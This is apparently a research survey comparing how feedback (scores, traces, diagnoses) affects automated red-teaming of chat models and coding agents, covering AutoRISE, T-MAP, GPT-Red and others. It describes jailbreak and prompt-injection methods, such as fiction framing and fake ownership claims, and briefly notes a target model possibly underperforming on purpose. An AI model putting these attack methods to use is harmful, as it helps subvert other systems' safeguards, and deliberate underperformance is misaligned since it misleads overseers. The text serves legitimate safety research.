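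RedAgent succeeded on more than 90 percent of goals on average against models of its time, usually with fewer than five queries, about half as many as rival methods needed. It also drew on a large collection of known jailbreak strategies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the diagnoses. A diagnosis is short enough to keep for many attempts and shows the attacker what to work on. But it leaves out the evidence, so if the evaluator misreads a reply, a planner that sees only the diagnosis is unlikely to detect the error.

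Statistics over many attempts can reveal patterns that no single trace contains, such as a technique that works on one target and never on another. But they omit the sequence of events within each attempt, so they often fit several explanations. AutoRISE's agent counted verdicts by judge and found that GPT-5.2 flagged 10 percent of replies from the harder targets as harmful, while DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged only 0.8 percent. The agent concluded that many attacks were succeeding without a majority of judges flagging them. The counts would look the same if GPT-5.2 were flagging harmless replies, and telling the two explanations apart requires reading the replies.

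### AutoRISE: a score to select edits, traces to suggest them

PAIR and TAP search for individual prompts, whereas AutoRISE searches for a program that writes prompts. The program is a single Python file containing templates, the mix of techniques, and the rules for choosing targets and types of harm. Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, may edit this file but not the code that runs the targets and computes the score. Each cycle has four steps:

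1. The agent reads its notes and the previous cycle's results, including individual replies and the judges' reasons.
2. It forms a hypothesis about why the last version succeeded or failed, and edits the program to test it.
3. The program attacks the targets for five minutes. Three judge models, which Gautam and colleagues had checked against human labels, assess every reply, and an attempt succeeds if at least two of them call the reply harmful.
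4. If the score has risen, the agent keeps the edit. If not, it restores the earlier version. In both cases it adds the hypothesis and the result to its notes.

The score combines five quantities, each between 0 and 1:

S = 0.60r + 0.10d + 0.10n + 0.10c + 0.10t

Here r is the share of attempts that succeed. The diversity term d is the average difference in meaning between the cycle's prompts, as measured by a separate model, and the novelty term n is the share of prompts that do not closely resemble any from the previous three cycles. The coverage terms are c, the share of eight harm categories with at least three successes, and t, the share of targets with at least one. In the best cycle of a test against GPT-4.1 alone, 85 percent of attempts succeeded and every category was covered. Success and coverage contributed 0.51 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.71 to a total score of 0.779, so diversity and novelty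 together added less than 0.07 of a possible 0.20.

The score is noisy because each cycle contains only a few dozen attempts. In one run, the agent left its program unchanged for the last 13 cycles, and the success rate still varied between 36 and 55 percent. The agent estimated in its notes that this variation moves the score by about 0.10 in either direction. An edit that raised the success rate by five points would add only 0.03 to the score. An edit with no effect would beat the previous score about half the time, so the rule must be keeping many useless edits and discarding some good ones. Running each version several times would make the decision more reliable but allow fewer edits.

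Gautam and colleagues ran AutoRISE for 36 cycles against four models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 3, and for 150 cycles against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, which were harder to break. The first run produced 579 successes in 1,341 attempts and the second 258 in 5,097. The two runs together cost $115.85 and took about 15.4 hours. The judges accounted for more than half of each run's cost. The itemised costs have no entry for the coding agent, which read the traces, so the total appears to exclude it.

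The researchers then made a set of 200 attack prompts from each run's successes. On five models that neither run had attacked, the set from the first run succeeded 40.0 percent of the time on average, compared with 23.0 percent for the best existing collection. The collections differ in too many ways for this comparison to show what the traces contributed.

AutoRISE's main controlled test varied what the agent could edit. Three agents started from the same program and attacked GPT-4.1 for 30 cycles.

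| What the agent could edit | Attempts succeeding, cycles 18–30 | Best cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only, such as the weight given to each technique | 46% | 55% |
| Numbers and prompt templates, including new ones | 64% | 83% |
| The whole program | 79% | 85% |

This test does not measure the value of traces, because all three agents were told to read the same replies and judges' reasons. No test in the appendices withholds the traces either. The results do suggest that reading traces is of limited use to an agent that may change only numbers, since it can work out why a template fails but cannot rewrite it.

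Even as a test of editing freedom, the comparison has weaknesses. Each agent had one run against one target. In its second cycle, the agent with full access brought in techniques from earlier AutoRISE runs, and its success rate rose from 21.1 to 50.0 percent. The numbers-only agent was also allowed to use what it remembered of earlier runs, but it could not add new techniques. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the ability to reuse old discoveries rather than make new ones. The three agents ran the same program in their first cycles but got success rates of 17.1, 30.0 and 21.1 percent, another sign that results from a single cycle are noisy.

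Gautam and colleagues argue that detailed diagnostics are more valuable than a single score, citing how the agent learned to send the cipher only to GPT-5.4 and a different attack only to o4-mini. But the agent needed only a success rate for each technique on each target to make that decision. This supports giving the attacker several scores instead of one, but it isn't evidence that the attacker needs the replies.

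A better example comes from the run against the four easier models. The success rate fell to zero for two cycles, although similar settings had previously reached 59 percent. The agent read the judges' reasons and found that the targets were writing dark fiction with no usable instructions. After the agent changed the program to ask for concrete content, the success rate rose to 30 percent in the next cycle and 71 percent three cycles later. The agent could not have distinguished harmless fiction from refusal using the scores alone. However, there was no comparison run with only scores, and an agent in such a run might have recovered by returning to an earlier version.

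### Predicting the result before the attack

AutoRISE's agent forms a hypothesis before each edit, but nothing in the loop checks whether a successful edit worked for the reason the agent gave. An edit can raise the score for an unrelated reason, and a false explanation then goes into the notes as a success. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system designed to prevent this. The system researches attacks on two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each running three different models.

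For each attempt, one model writes a hypothesis stating what weakness the attack will exploit, which actions the target should take if the hypothesis is right, and what observation would refute it. A second model writes an attack to test the hypothesis, and the target runs on it in a fresh sandbox. A third model compares the trace with the prediction and marks the hypothesis as confirmed, falsified or inconclusive. An attack that succeeds by some other route does not confirm the hypothesis. In one example, the hypothesis was that the target would accept a claim of ownership without checking where the credentials came from. A trace showing that the target made that check would refute it.

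The system keeps an explanation for later use only after repeated tests. With C confirmations and F falsifications, the rule requires that

C ≥ 3 and (C + 1) / (C + F + 2) ≥ 0.6

At least one of the confirmations must also be an attack that the benchmark's judge counted as successful. Three confirmations and one falsification give 4/6, or 0.67, which is enough. A second falsification lowers the figure to 4/7, or 0.57, and the explanation no longer qualifies.

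To test whether the explanations were useful, Mao and colleagues had a model pick one for each new task and write a single attack without feedback. These attacks succeeded on 47.0 percent of tasks, averaged over three benchmarks and all six combinations of agent and model. An adapted version of AutoRISE, the strongest rival search method, reached 32.8 percent with the same research models and more queries. Both systems could draw on detailed results during the search, so the gap may come from how they used them. But AutoRISE was designed for chat models and had at most 20 cycles here, which may also have contributed to the gap.

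The other rival methods used Qwen-3.7-Max to write their attacks, while the new system used Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. When Mao and colleagues ran the new system with Qwen-3.7-Max against one target model, it tied with the best rival on one benchmark, led by only about one point on another, and led by 33.9 percent to 23.2 percent on the third. The attacks published by the benchmarks' developers succeeded on about 37 percent of tasks without any search, more than any of the rival methods, and slightly outperformed the new system on one benchmark.

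An ablation comes closer to isolating the value of the trace. In it, the system kept explanations whenever the judge reported a success, without checking them against what the target had done. The success rate on new tasks fell in all 18 settings, by 13.36 points on average. This is fairly strong evidence that checking explanations against the trace helps. It doesn't show how well an attacker would do without the trace, because the attacker in the ablation still had access to it.

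### How trace-reading fails

The most obvious danger of reading the trace is a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Over 1,228 attempts, Mao and colleagues' system kept 117 explanations and recorded 269 ideas that failed. Many of the failed ideas were speculative, so the ratio is not an error rate for trace-reading. Some of the rejected ideas had accompanied successful attacks, but the trace showed that the target had complied for an unrelated reason. A system given only the outcome would have credited the wrong cause.

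AutoRISE's notes contain a diagnosis that is arithmetically wrong. The numbers-only agent lowered the token limit and ran larger batches, which doubled the attempts per cycle from about 40 to 80. The success rate rose to 45 percent, and the explanation in the notes is that the extra attempts caused the rise. More attempts should produce more successes, but not a higher expected success rate. The cause must be something else, perhaps the lower token limit or chance. The agent with full access reached almost the opposite conclusion, that the success rate fell when a cycle had more than about 50 attempts.

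Overfitting to one run is easier to document. Gautam and colleagues report that one technique succeeded in three out of three attempts, so the agent used it more, and it then failed twelve times in a row. Another succeeded in six out of six attempts, then in only four out of thirteen. Such streaks are common when an agent tracks many techniques at once. A technique that works one time in five has less than a 1 percent chance of succeeding three times in a row. But if nine such techniques each get three attempts per cycle, there is about an even chance that at least one will have a perfect cycle within the first ten.

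Single successes can mislead in the same way. AutoRISE instructs its agent to study each rare success against a hard target and ask why it worked when fifty others failed. But when the researchers later sent prompts from the harder run to the targets again, the prompts succeeded only about 29 percent of the time on GPT-5.4 and 43 percent on o4-mini. The researchers attribute this to randomness in the targets' replies. Many of these attacks therefore worked partly by luck, which the agent cannot detect by reading one trace closely.

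Repeated confirmation guards against this, though the measured benefit is modest. When Mao and colleagues let their system accept an explanation after its first successful attack, the average success rate on new tasks fell by about four points, and in two of the 18 settings it rose. They also tested the system without its critic, a separate model that reviews the research every ten attempts for repetition, gaps and attacks that merely exploit the judge. In one setting, removing the critic barely changed the success rate during the search, from 74.00 to 72.46 percent, but lowered the rate on new tasks from 75.56 to 57.78 percent. The average loss across all settings was smaller, about six points. An attacker can therefore succeed during the search while learning lessons that do not carry over to new tasks.

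Irrelevant detail is a third danger, but the evidence for it is mostly design choices. Xu and colleagues had their evaluator condense replies partly because long ones might mislead the attacker. In Mao and colleagues' system, a model looking for a new kind of weakness sees only counts of what the system has already found. According to its instructions, reading more would anchor it to earlier ideas. The ablations did not vary this restriction, so they don't show whether it helps.

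A target's stated reasoning can also mislead, because the text a model generates may not describe what caused its behaviour. An agent might write that it refused a request because it came from an outsider, when a particular phrase had triggered the refusal. An attacker that believed this would change the apparent sender and leave the phrase in place. AutoRISE's records have no entry for the target's reasoning, which reduces the problem, but a reply can still include a stated reason for refusing. Mao and colleagues' traces include reasoning on one benchmark, but each hypothesis must predict observable actions, so confirmation doesn't depend on the target's account. Neither study measures how often stated reasoning is wrong.

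The surest way to check a diagnosis is to remove the supposed cause and repeat the attack. Mao and colleagues did this for seven families of attack, for example by requiring real authorisation before a privileged action. Success rates fell by 36 points on average. This supports the diagnoses, although a strict check on dangerous actions would stop many attacks whatever their cause. The attacks that still worked are more informative. On Kimi-K2.6, all nine attacks that presented the task as fiction worked before the change, and seven still worked after it. Either the change did not remove the supposed cause, or the diagnosis had missed another one.

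## What do red-teaming experiments show when the feedback changes?

No published red-teaming study appears to have compared scores with traces directly at a useful scale. Such a study would run one attacker against one target with the same evaluator and query budget, and change only whether the attacker sees the score, the trace, or both after each attempt. The closest match is an ablation in *Proteus* (2026), a paper on testing add-ons for AI agents. The search succeeded in 80 percent of runs with structured feedback and 60 percent with only a number, but there were apparently five runs of each, so the gap is a single run.

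*Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* compares two kinds of score more carefully. Training on weighted progress scores produced a more successful attacker than training on binary verdicts. Extra training alone does not explain its success, since ordinary supervised fine-tuning left the attacker with a success rate of 26.7 percent, slightly below the untrained version's 28.0 percent.

The experiments with traces are less controlled. Some compare using traces to using no feedback, and others change who reads the trace or what else the attacker knows.

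### Feedback compared with independent attempts

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. The attacker saves an attack in a file and calls a tool that runs the target on it. The tool returns the target's trace and token probabilities, along with feedback from judge models. The attacker can then edit the file and try again, or write a program that generates variations.

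To measure the value of this set-up, the team gave an attacker model with no special training for the task a fixed number of queries. The model used them either in sequence, with all earlier results in view, or as independent attempts (best-of-N sampling). The attacker was an internal OpenAI model without the usual training to refuse, and the target belonged to the GPT-5 series. In each task, the attacker filled in a low-priority message, such as a user's, and tried to make the target break a rule set in a higher-priority one. The ASR was the share of tasks with at least one success.

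Sequential attempts broke more tasks than independent ones for the same number of queries, and the gap was largest at high query counts. Wallace and colleagues show this in a graph without giving the figures. Because the tool returned every signal together, the experiment cannot show whether the trace, the token probabilities or the judges' feedback made the difference. The independent attacker also couldn't see its earlier attempts, so it may have written much the same attack many times. A sequential attacker could avoid this even if the tool returned nothing. Both versions ran the target equally often, but the sequential attacker processed a growing history, so the total computation probably differed.

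*CoER* (2026) reports a test that removes parts of the attacker's history separately. A trained attacker planted at most three injections per task for an agent running on Qwen3.5-9B. With the full history, 460 of 1,187 attacks (38.8 percent) succeeded. Without traces or any memory of earlier attempts, 351 (29.6 percent) succeeded. The standard error of the difference is about two points, so the nine-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

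Three other versions of the attacker also did worse than the one with the full history. One could not see its own earlier attacks, another could not see how the target's behaviour had changed, and a third received a history from other tasks. The third is a useful control because it shows the attacker needed relevant history and not just more text. But an attacker trained with feedback may depend on it, so removing feedback at test time could reduce performance more than never providing it.

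Neither experiment has a score-only version, though both come closer to one than they might seem to. As with PAIR, a binary score adds nothing if the search stops at its first success, because every earlier attempt has the same score. An attacker that could read its earlier attempts but knew only that they had failed would probably do somewhat better than one making independent attempts and worse than one with traces. An attacker given graded scores might do better still, but neither experiment tests this.

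How much feedback helps also depends on the attacker. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and was trained with reinforcement learning to attack other models that were training against it. With the same number of tool calls, it succeeded more often than GPT-5.5. In a test on ten data-theft scenarios, both models could carry lessons from one attempt to the next. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

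In one search for a secret four-digit PIN, GPT-Red repeatedly divided the possible PINs into groups to narrow them down. If each answer cuts the possibilities tenfold, four answers identify one PIN among 10,000. A check for whether the whole PIN had leaked would count all the earlier attempts as identical failures, even though the attacker can learn from each one.

### Adding traces to a search that already uses scores

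*T-MAP* offers better evidence on what traces add to scores, because it compares its method with several others, including a similar search that selects by score without analysing traces. The attacks are requests that a malicious user might type to an agent with access to tools. The experiments cover five environments: code execution, Slack, Gmail, a web browser and a file system.

T-MAP keeps an archive with 64 cells, one for each combination of eight kinds of harm and eight styles of attack. Each cell holds the best prompt found so far and its trace. A round has four steps:

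1. The program picks a cell to improve at random, and a second cell whose prompt has worked well.
2. An analyst model reads both traces. It works out why the second cell's prompt succeeded and why the first cell's prompt failed.
3. The attacker writes a new prompt for the first cell, using these two diagnoses and a tool-call graph.
4. The target runs on the new prompt, and a judge assigns the trace a level from 0 (refused) to 3 (harm fully carried out). The new prompt replaces the old one if its level is higher. If the levels are equal, the judge compares the two traces.

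For each step from one tool to another, the tool-call graph records the number of successes and failures and the reasons for them. After Run B of the email example, the graph would add one failure to the step from finding the file to calling the mail tool, and record that the mail tool accepts only internal recipients. If prompts with other goals hit the same error, their failures would be added to the same step, and the attacker could plan around it. Unlike the diagnoses, which cover two runs in detail, the graph summarises every run so far.

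Each of the four iterative methods had 300 attempts against GPT-5-mini per environment, or about five per cell. DeepSeek-V3.2 served as attacker, analyst and judge. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of cells whose best prompt reached level 3.

| Method | What the attacker uses to write a new prompt | Cells refused | Cells fully successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent trials | The kind of harm, the style and the list of tools | 63.1% | 10.0% |
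| Refinement | The cell's own last trace and the judge's analysis of the failure | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Evolution | A successful prompt from another cell | 23.1% | 32.5% |
| T-MAP | A successful prompt from another cell, two diagnoses and the tool-call graph | 12.5% | 57.8% |

Refinement differs from independent trials mainly in giving the attacker a trace and an analysis of it. That feedback raised the number of successful cells from 32 to 50 out of 320. Evolution succeeded in 104 cells without analysing any traces, which looks at first like evidence against using traces.

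The better explanation is that evolution could reuse successes across goals. Most early attempts failed because the target refused, as it did in 87.8 percent of cells when the attacker wrote only one prompt per cell. A refusal at level 0 involves no tool calls, so its trace contains little beyond the refusal and gave refinement little information to use. Refinement also had only about five attempts to find wording the target would accept, whereas evolution could reuse wording from a cell where it had already worked. The comparison is therefore between a trace of one failure and an example of success, and the example was more useful on average.

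The averages conceal large differences between environments:

| Environment | Refinement | Evolution | T-MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution | 3.1% | 48.4% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 10.9% | 28.1% | 64.1% |
| Gmail | 15.6% | 10.9% | 46.9% |
| Web browser | 7.8% | 3.1% | 37.5% |
| File system | 40.6% | 71.9% | 84.4% |

In Gmail and the browser, refinement beat evolution by only three cells each. T-MAP's advantage over evolution ranged from 8 points in code execution to 36 in Slack and Gmail. In the browser, evolution got past outright refusal in about 59 percent of cells but succeeded fully in only 3 percent. Its borrowed wording evidently got the agent to start but didn't ensure that it could finish. A trace should help most in these cases, because it shows which tool call failed and why.

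An ablation supports this interpretation. The full system succeeded in 58.4 percent of cells, which differs slightly from the main result, probably because the numbers come from separate runs. Removing the tool-call graph lowered the success rate to 45.7 percent and raised the share of cells ending in a tool error from 11.0 to 20.1 percent, while refusals barely changed. Removing the diagnoses lowered the success rate to 49.8 percent and raised refusals from 11.9 to 15.6 percent. The graph mainly helped the attacker choose workable sequences of tools, and the diagnoses helped it find wording that the target would accept.

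If Evolution otherwise matches T-MAP, it can serve as the version with neither component. Adding only the diagnoses then raises the success rate from 32.5 to 45.7 percent, adding only the graph raises it to 49.8, and adding both raises it to 58.4. Each component therefore helps without the other, and much of the benefit comes from the graph's statistics, which a program could keep without showing the attacker any full traces. A search that used several agents' tools at once also supports the graph. About 46 percent of the distinct tool sequences that T-MAP found in that search moved from one set of tools to another, compared with 14 to 23 percent for the other methods.

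However, T-MAP has a larger overall budget than evolution. Both run the target 300 times, but T-MAP also uses an analyst to read traces and a model to update the graph. The experiment doesn't show how well evolution would have done if it had used an equal budget for more attempts. It also doesn't show how well an attacker would do with the raw traces, because T-MAP's attacker works from diagnoses and the graph.

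The same model wrote the attacks and judged them. In a check on 96 attacks, the levels it assigned correlated well with those assigned by human annotators (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). But T-MAP had produced all 96, so the judge could still have favoured T-MAP over its rivals.

### Which parts of a trace help with diagnosis

If traces help, it matters who reads them and what they contain. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of diagnosing a failed attack. In the first, a separate session of the target's model read a record of the run and served as critic. In the second, the researchers kept the target's own session open after the failure and asked it where the attack had stopped working, which instruction or observation was responsible, and what would need to change. In both cases, a separate attacker using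 the same model received the diagnosis and wrote the next attempt.

The tasks covered telecom services, office workflows, customer management and coding. Some attacks were direct requests from a malicious user, and others were prompt injections, which the study calls indirect attacks. A program checked the final state of the environment to determine whether an attack had succeeded. The attack success rate (ASR) was the share of tasks in which an attack succeeded within the budget.

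Self-diagnosis raised the overall attack success rate from 57.3 to 63.2 percent. The gain was larger for indirect attacks, from 49.4 to 56.8 percent, than for direct ones, from 73.1 to 76.0 percent. When Kang and colleagues also had the target's session write the next attack, the overall rate fell to 46.2 percent. The table gives the results for each model and the agent software that ran it. The GPT-5.5 figures come from a separate test on selected tasks.

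| Target and software | Attack | Separate critic | Target diagnoses | Target diagnoses and writes the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, Google ADK | Direct | 42.5% | 43.5% | 38.1% |
| | Indirect | 26.8% | 43.0% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK | Direct | 75.7% | 85.5% | 60.6% |
| | Indirect | 55.5% | 66.1% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | Direct | 80.5% | 86.2% | 56.7% |
| | Indirect | 56.8% | 61.4% | 42.7% |
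| GPT-5.5, OpenAI Agents SDK | Direct | 56.0% | 63.0% | 59.3% |
| | Indirect | 37.8% | 42.8% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.5, OpenClaw | Direct | 57.4% | 64.7% | 62.3% |
| | Indirect | 41.3% | 52.6% | 42.0% |

Self-diagnosis did better in all ten rows, which makes a fluke unlikely. However, it made indirect attacks that sought improper refunds from the telecom agent less successful against all three main targets, in one case lowering the attack success rate (ASR) from 61.9 to 28.6 percent.

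The target's session has a fuller record of the run than a separate critic is likely to receive. It still contains the exact instructions, tool results and, where the software exposes it, the reasoning behind each decision. In Run A of the email example, the tool calls show only that the agent stopped after opening the message. Its reasoning might include the sentence that made it stop, and the attacker could then rewrite that sentence.

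To test this explanation, Kang and colleagues removed only the target's reasoning from the session before asking for a diagnosis. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the target, the ASR fell from 42 to 25 percent for direct attacks and from 31 to 17 percent for indirect ones. With GPT-5.1 in the OpenAI Agents SDK, it fell from 71 to 65 percent for direct attacks and from 82 to 67 percent for indirect ones. Seeing the reasoning therefore helped the attacker overall in these tests, even though a target's stated reasoning can be wrong about why it refused.

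Reasoning may account for much of the advantage of self-diagnosis. For indirect attacks on GPT-5.1 in the OpenAI Agents SDK, removing the reasoning led to a 15-point drop, while switching from a separate critic to self-diagnosis led to a 10.6-point gain. If so, a separate critic that could read the reasoning might do nearly as well. The study's results don't establish this, partly because the study does not specify what record the separate critic received.

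The two tests also don't seem to use the same tasks. With its full context intact, GPT-5.1's session led to an attack success rate of 82 percent for indirect attacks in the reasoning test and 66.1 percent in the main comparison. For direct attacks, the rates were 71 and 85.5 percent. These differences are about as large as the effects the study measures.

There are other reasons to treat the exact figures with caution. The paper doesn't report how many attempts were allowed per task, how many tasks were in each group, or whether the team repeated the runs. The largest gain in any domain, from 44.4 to 66.7 percent for direct attacks on office workflows, would match an increase from four to six successes out of nine. The totals also don't fit the breakdown by target. If the three main targets have the same weights in both conditions, and those weights produce the reported 73.1 percent for direct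 attacks with a separate critic, the gain from self-diagnosis must be at least 4.8 points, but the reported gain is 2.9. The two totals probably cover different sets of runs.

The experiment compares one trace-based diagnosis with another, since even the separate critic reads some record of the run. No version of the attacker worked from the score alone. The results are therefore evidence about which parts of a trace are useful and who should read them, but they don't show how much a diagnosis adds to a score.

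The experiments also show that a good diagnosis doesn't help if the model won't act on it. When the target had to write the next attack itself, the share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9 to 47.8 percent. For GPT-5.1 in OpenClaw, it rose from almost zero to 84 percent. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, the same model refused on only 3.6 percent of tasks but still wrote much weaker attacks. Kang and colleagues suggest that it may have been underperforming without openly refusing, but note that its behaviour doesn't establish a motive.

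### When better feedback made little difference

Two experiments on chat models found little or no benefit from improving the feedback. In *REPRO*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) describe an evolutionary search that classifies each refusal by the kind of defence behind it, looks up a ranked list of counter-strategies, and records which ones it has already tried on that goal. They call this structured failure analysis. It reduces the diagnosis to a fixed set of labels, much like the failure modes in AutoPI.

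The ablation compared the search with and without the whole analysis on 50 harmful requests, for up to 100 rounds each. Against GPT-4o-mini, the search succeeded on all 50 requests in both conditions. Against Llama-3.3-70B, it succeeded on 49 with the analysis and 47 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The analysis did not make the search faster either. On GPT-4o-mini, the search was somewhat slower with the analysis, although that difference was no longer significant after correcting for multiple tests.

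The test had little chance of showing a benefit. A search that already breaks every request cannot improve its success rate, and half of the successful searches against each target needed no more than three rounds, so there were few failures to analyse. Each search could also run the target about 2,100 times on one request, whereas T-MAP had about five attempts per cell. A diagnosis that saves a few attempts could matter greatly for T-MAP but have no effect on the final success rate here. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the analysis might help on goals that resist for longer than 100 rounds, but they did not test this, and they ran each version only once.

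Removing parts of the search that relied on scores lowered the success rate more. The program normally favours strategies with a good record of success. When it chose strategies at random instead, the success rate fell to 88 percent on GPT-4o-mini and 90 percent on Llama-3.3-70B. When it stopped carrying its highest-scoring prompts into the next round, the rates were 90 and 94 percent. In this system, the record of past success therefore seems to have been more useful than the failure analysis. However, choosing strategies at random also removed a part of the selection rule that used the failure analysis, so the comparison does not fully separate the two. With 50 requests, none of the individual differences was statistically significant after correction.

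*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) varied the quality of the score by running PAIR with judges of different ability and two fixed attackers, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. As in the original method, the attacker saw the target's reply and the judge's feedback after each attack. A separate classifier then checked every reply, so a lenient judge could not inflate the final result.

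Panfilov and colleagues measured success in two ways. ASR@25, the share of goals for which any of 25 prompts succeeded, stayed almost constant whichever judge was in the loop. ASR@1, which counts only the prompt that the judge ranked highest for each goal, rose with the judge's ability. A better judge was therefore better at picking the strongest prompt from those already written, but it did not help the attacker write stronger ones. The researchers conclude that an expensive judge is unnecessary inside the loop, because it can select the best prompts afterwards.

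That conclusion may not hold for other searches. PAIR follows up each failed attempt whatever its score, so an inaccurate score does little harm. TAP and evolutionary searches use scores to choose which prompts to build on, so inaccurate scores can make them drop the best prompts, which can affect everything that follows. Both attackers were also small models that may not have been able to make good use of a score. Since every version had a judge, the experiment shows the effect of a better score but not the effect of having a score at all.

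The result fits Mehrotra and colleagues' test of TAP, where a binary score worked as well as a ten-point grade. In both cases the attacker could see from the target's reply whether it had refused, changed the subject or partly complied, so a score added little. This finding doesn't necessarily extend to attacks on agents, whose final replies reveal much less.

The attacker's ability had a much clearer effect. Across more than 600 attacker-target pairs, Panfilov and colleagues found that an attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test. Giving traces to a strong attacker and scores to a weak one would therefore make it hard to separate the effect of feedback from the effect of ability.

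### What each experiment varied and held fixed

In the table, percentages refer to tasks, cells or runs as described above, and the result for the richer feedback comes first.

| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | Sequential attempts with traces, token probabilities and judges' feedback, or independent attempts | Attacker, target and number of queries | Sequential attempts broke more tasks; no figures given |
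| *CoER* | Traces and history, or neither | Attacker, target and limit of three injections | 38.8% against 29.6% |
| *T-MAP*, refinement | The cell's own trace with an analysis, or no feedback | Attacker, target, judge and 300 attempts | 15.6% against 10.0% |
| *T-MAP*, full system | Diagnoses and tool-call graph added to evolution, or evolution alone | Attacker, target, judge and 300 attempts, but not the cost of analysis | 57.8% against 32.5% |
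| *T-MAP*, ablation | Diagnoses or graph removed | The rest of the system | 58.4% against 49.8% without diagnoses and 45.7% without the graph |
| Kang and colleagues, critic | Diagnosis by the target's own session or a separate one | Model in every role and evaluator; budget not reported | 63.2% against 57.3% |
| Kang and colleagues, reasoning | Reasoning kept in the session or removed | Target, attacker and the rest of the session | Reasoning added 6 to 17 points |
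| Alotaibi and Ahmed | Structured failure analysis, or none | Attacker, targets, judge and limit of 100 rounds | 100% against 100%, and 98% against 94% |
| Panfilov and colleagues | Ability of the judge in the loop | Attacker, final evaluator and 25 prompts | Little change in ASR@25; better judges raised ASR@1 |
| *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* | Training on weighted progress scores or binary verdicts | Starting attacker, target and final evaluator | Weighted progress scores did better, at 41.8% |
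| *Proteus* | Structured feedback, or only a number | The rest of the system, as far as described | 80% against 60%, apparently with five runs of each |

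## What do feedback experiments on ordinary tasks show?

Outside red-teaming, researchers have come closer to running the missing experiment. They have a language model, the optimiser, repeatedly revise a prompt, a program or a set of tools, much as an attacker revises its attacks. In some studies, they changed little except the feedback the optimiser received. The tasks include classifying texts, answering customers and speeding up programs. Most have a reliable measure of success, and models have no reason to refuse them, so the effect of feedback is easier to isolate. However, these tasks lack some of the main difficulties of red-teaming.

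### Scores, summaries and full traces

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison. It optimises harnesses, the code around a language model that decides what the model stores, retrieves and sees. The optimiser is Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, the same coding agent that rewrites attack programs in AutoRISE. After each candidate harness runs, the system saves the harness's source code, scores and traces in a new folder, and the agent searches these folders with ordinary command-line tools. In one run on coding tasks, the agent read a median of 82 files before proposing each new harness. About 41 percent of the files were source code and 40 percent were traces.

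The team tested each kind of feedback on text classification. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, received labelled examples one at a time and then labelled new ones. It predicted criminal charges from case descriptions, diseases from symptoms, and the ingredients of a chemical reaction from its product. The coding agent tried to write a better harness for this model. In one condition it saw only the scores of earlier candidates, in another it also saw summaries written by a language model, and in the full version it could open the traces. It could read the earlier candidates' code in all three conditions. The table also includes a control in which the optimiser wrote independent candidates from the same starting point.

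| Feedback to the optimiser | Median candidate | Best candidate | Candidates better than no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (independent attempts) | 34.0% | 44.2% | Not reported |
| Scores | 34.6% | 41.3% | 26 |
| Scores and summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% | 23 |
| Scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% | 39 |

With traces, the median candidate was better than the best candidate from any other condition. Scores apparently didn't help, since the optimiser did about as well with independent attempts. Adding summaries barely changed the median and gave a slightly worse best candidate, though the 2.6-point difference could easily be chance.

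The 15-point gap between traces and the other conditions is too large to dismiss, but it may overstate the benefit. These accuracies come from the examples used during the search, and the optimiser with traces could read the model's work on those same examples. On separate test data, the selected harness scored 48.6 percent, 7.7 points better than the best hand-designed harness. But Lee and colleagues give no test results for the versions without traces, so some of the 15-point gap could be overfitting. They also appear to have run one search per condition, and later candidates build on earlier ones, so the 39 good candidates are not independent successes.

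According to the agent's log from the coding tasks, its first two candidates fixed different bugs but completed only 58.9 and 57.8 percent of tasks, compared with 64.4 percent for the starting harness. The agent noticed that both candidates also contained the same rewritten prompt. It restored the original prompt, kept the fixes and got 63.3 percent. Code and scores were enough to identify the shared change, but the agent probably needed the traces to find out why it did harm. According to its notes, the new prompt had told the model to clean up, and the model had deleted things it still needed.

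### Why MoMHa is not a replication

*MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) reports best accuracies of 41.0 percent with scores, 34.9 percent with scores and summaries, and 57.0 percent with full traces. These numbers may not independently confirm the result in *Meta-Harness*, because the appendix that reports them describes no separate experiment. The 34.9 is exactly the median for summaries in *Meta-Harness*, and the other two numbers are within 0.3 points of its best results.

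The numbers also don't fit the set-up the paper describes elsewhere. Each search used 50 examples, and each text classification was either right or wrong, so a single pass could only score a multiple of 2 percent, which 57.0 is not. Another harness for the same task reached 86.0 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5, the model used during the search, far above the supposed best of 57.0 percent. The three numbers may come from the earlier paper or from a run the paper doesn't describe, and in either case they are not independent evidence.

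A larger comparison in the same paper showed almost no benefit from traces. The MoMHa system improves harnesses for accuracy, safety and token use together. One version of its optimiser received traces and separate scores for the three aims, while another received only a single combined score. Across 17 kinds of task, the resulting harnesses averaged 64.1 percent with traces and 63.9 percent without. The version with traces did better on ten. On text classification, it scored 73.0 percent, compared with 71.0 percent for the other version.

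Mukherjee and Tanjim argue that traces matter more for safety. Three of the tasks test whether a model refuses requests that would be dangerous or illegal for a particular user while still helping other users. The average score on these tasks rose from 0.754 to 0.781 with traces, but only because accuracy on requests involving physical health rose from 66.7 to 75.5 percent. Scores on the other two tasks fell slightly.

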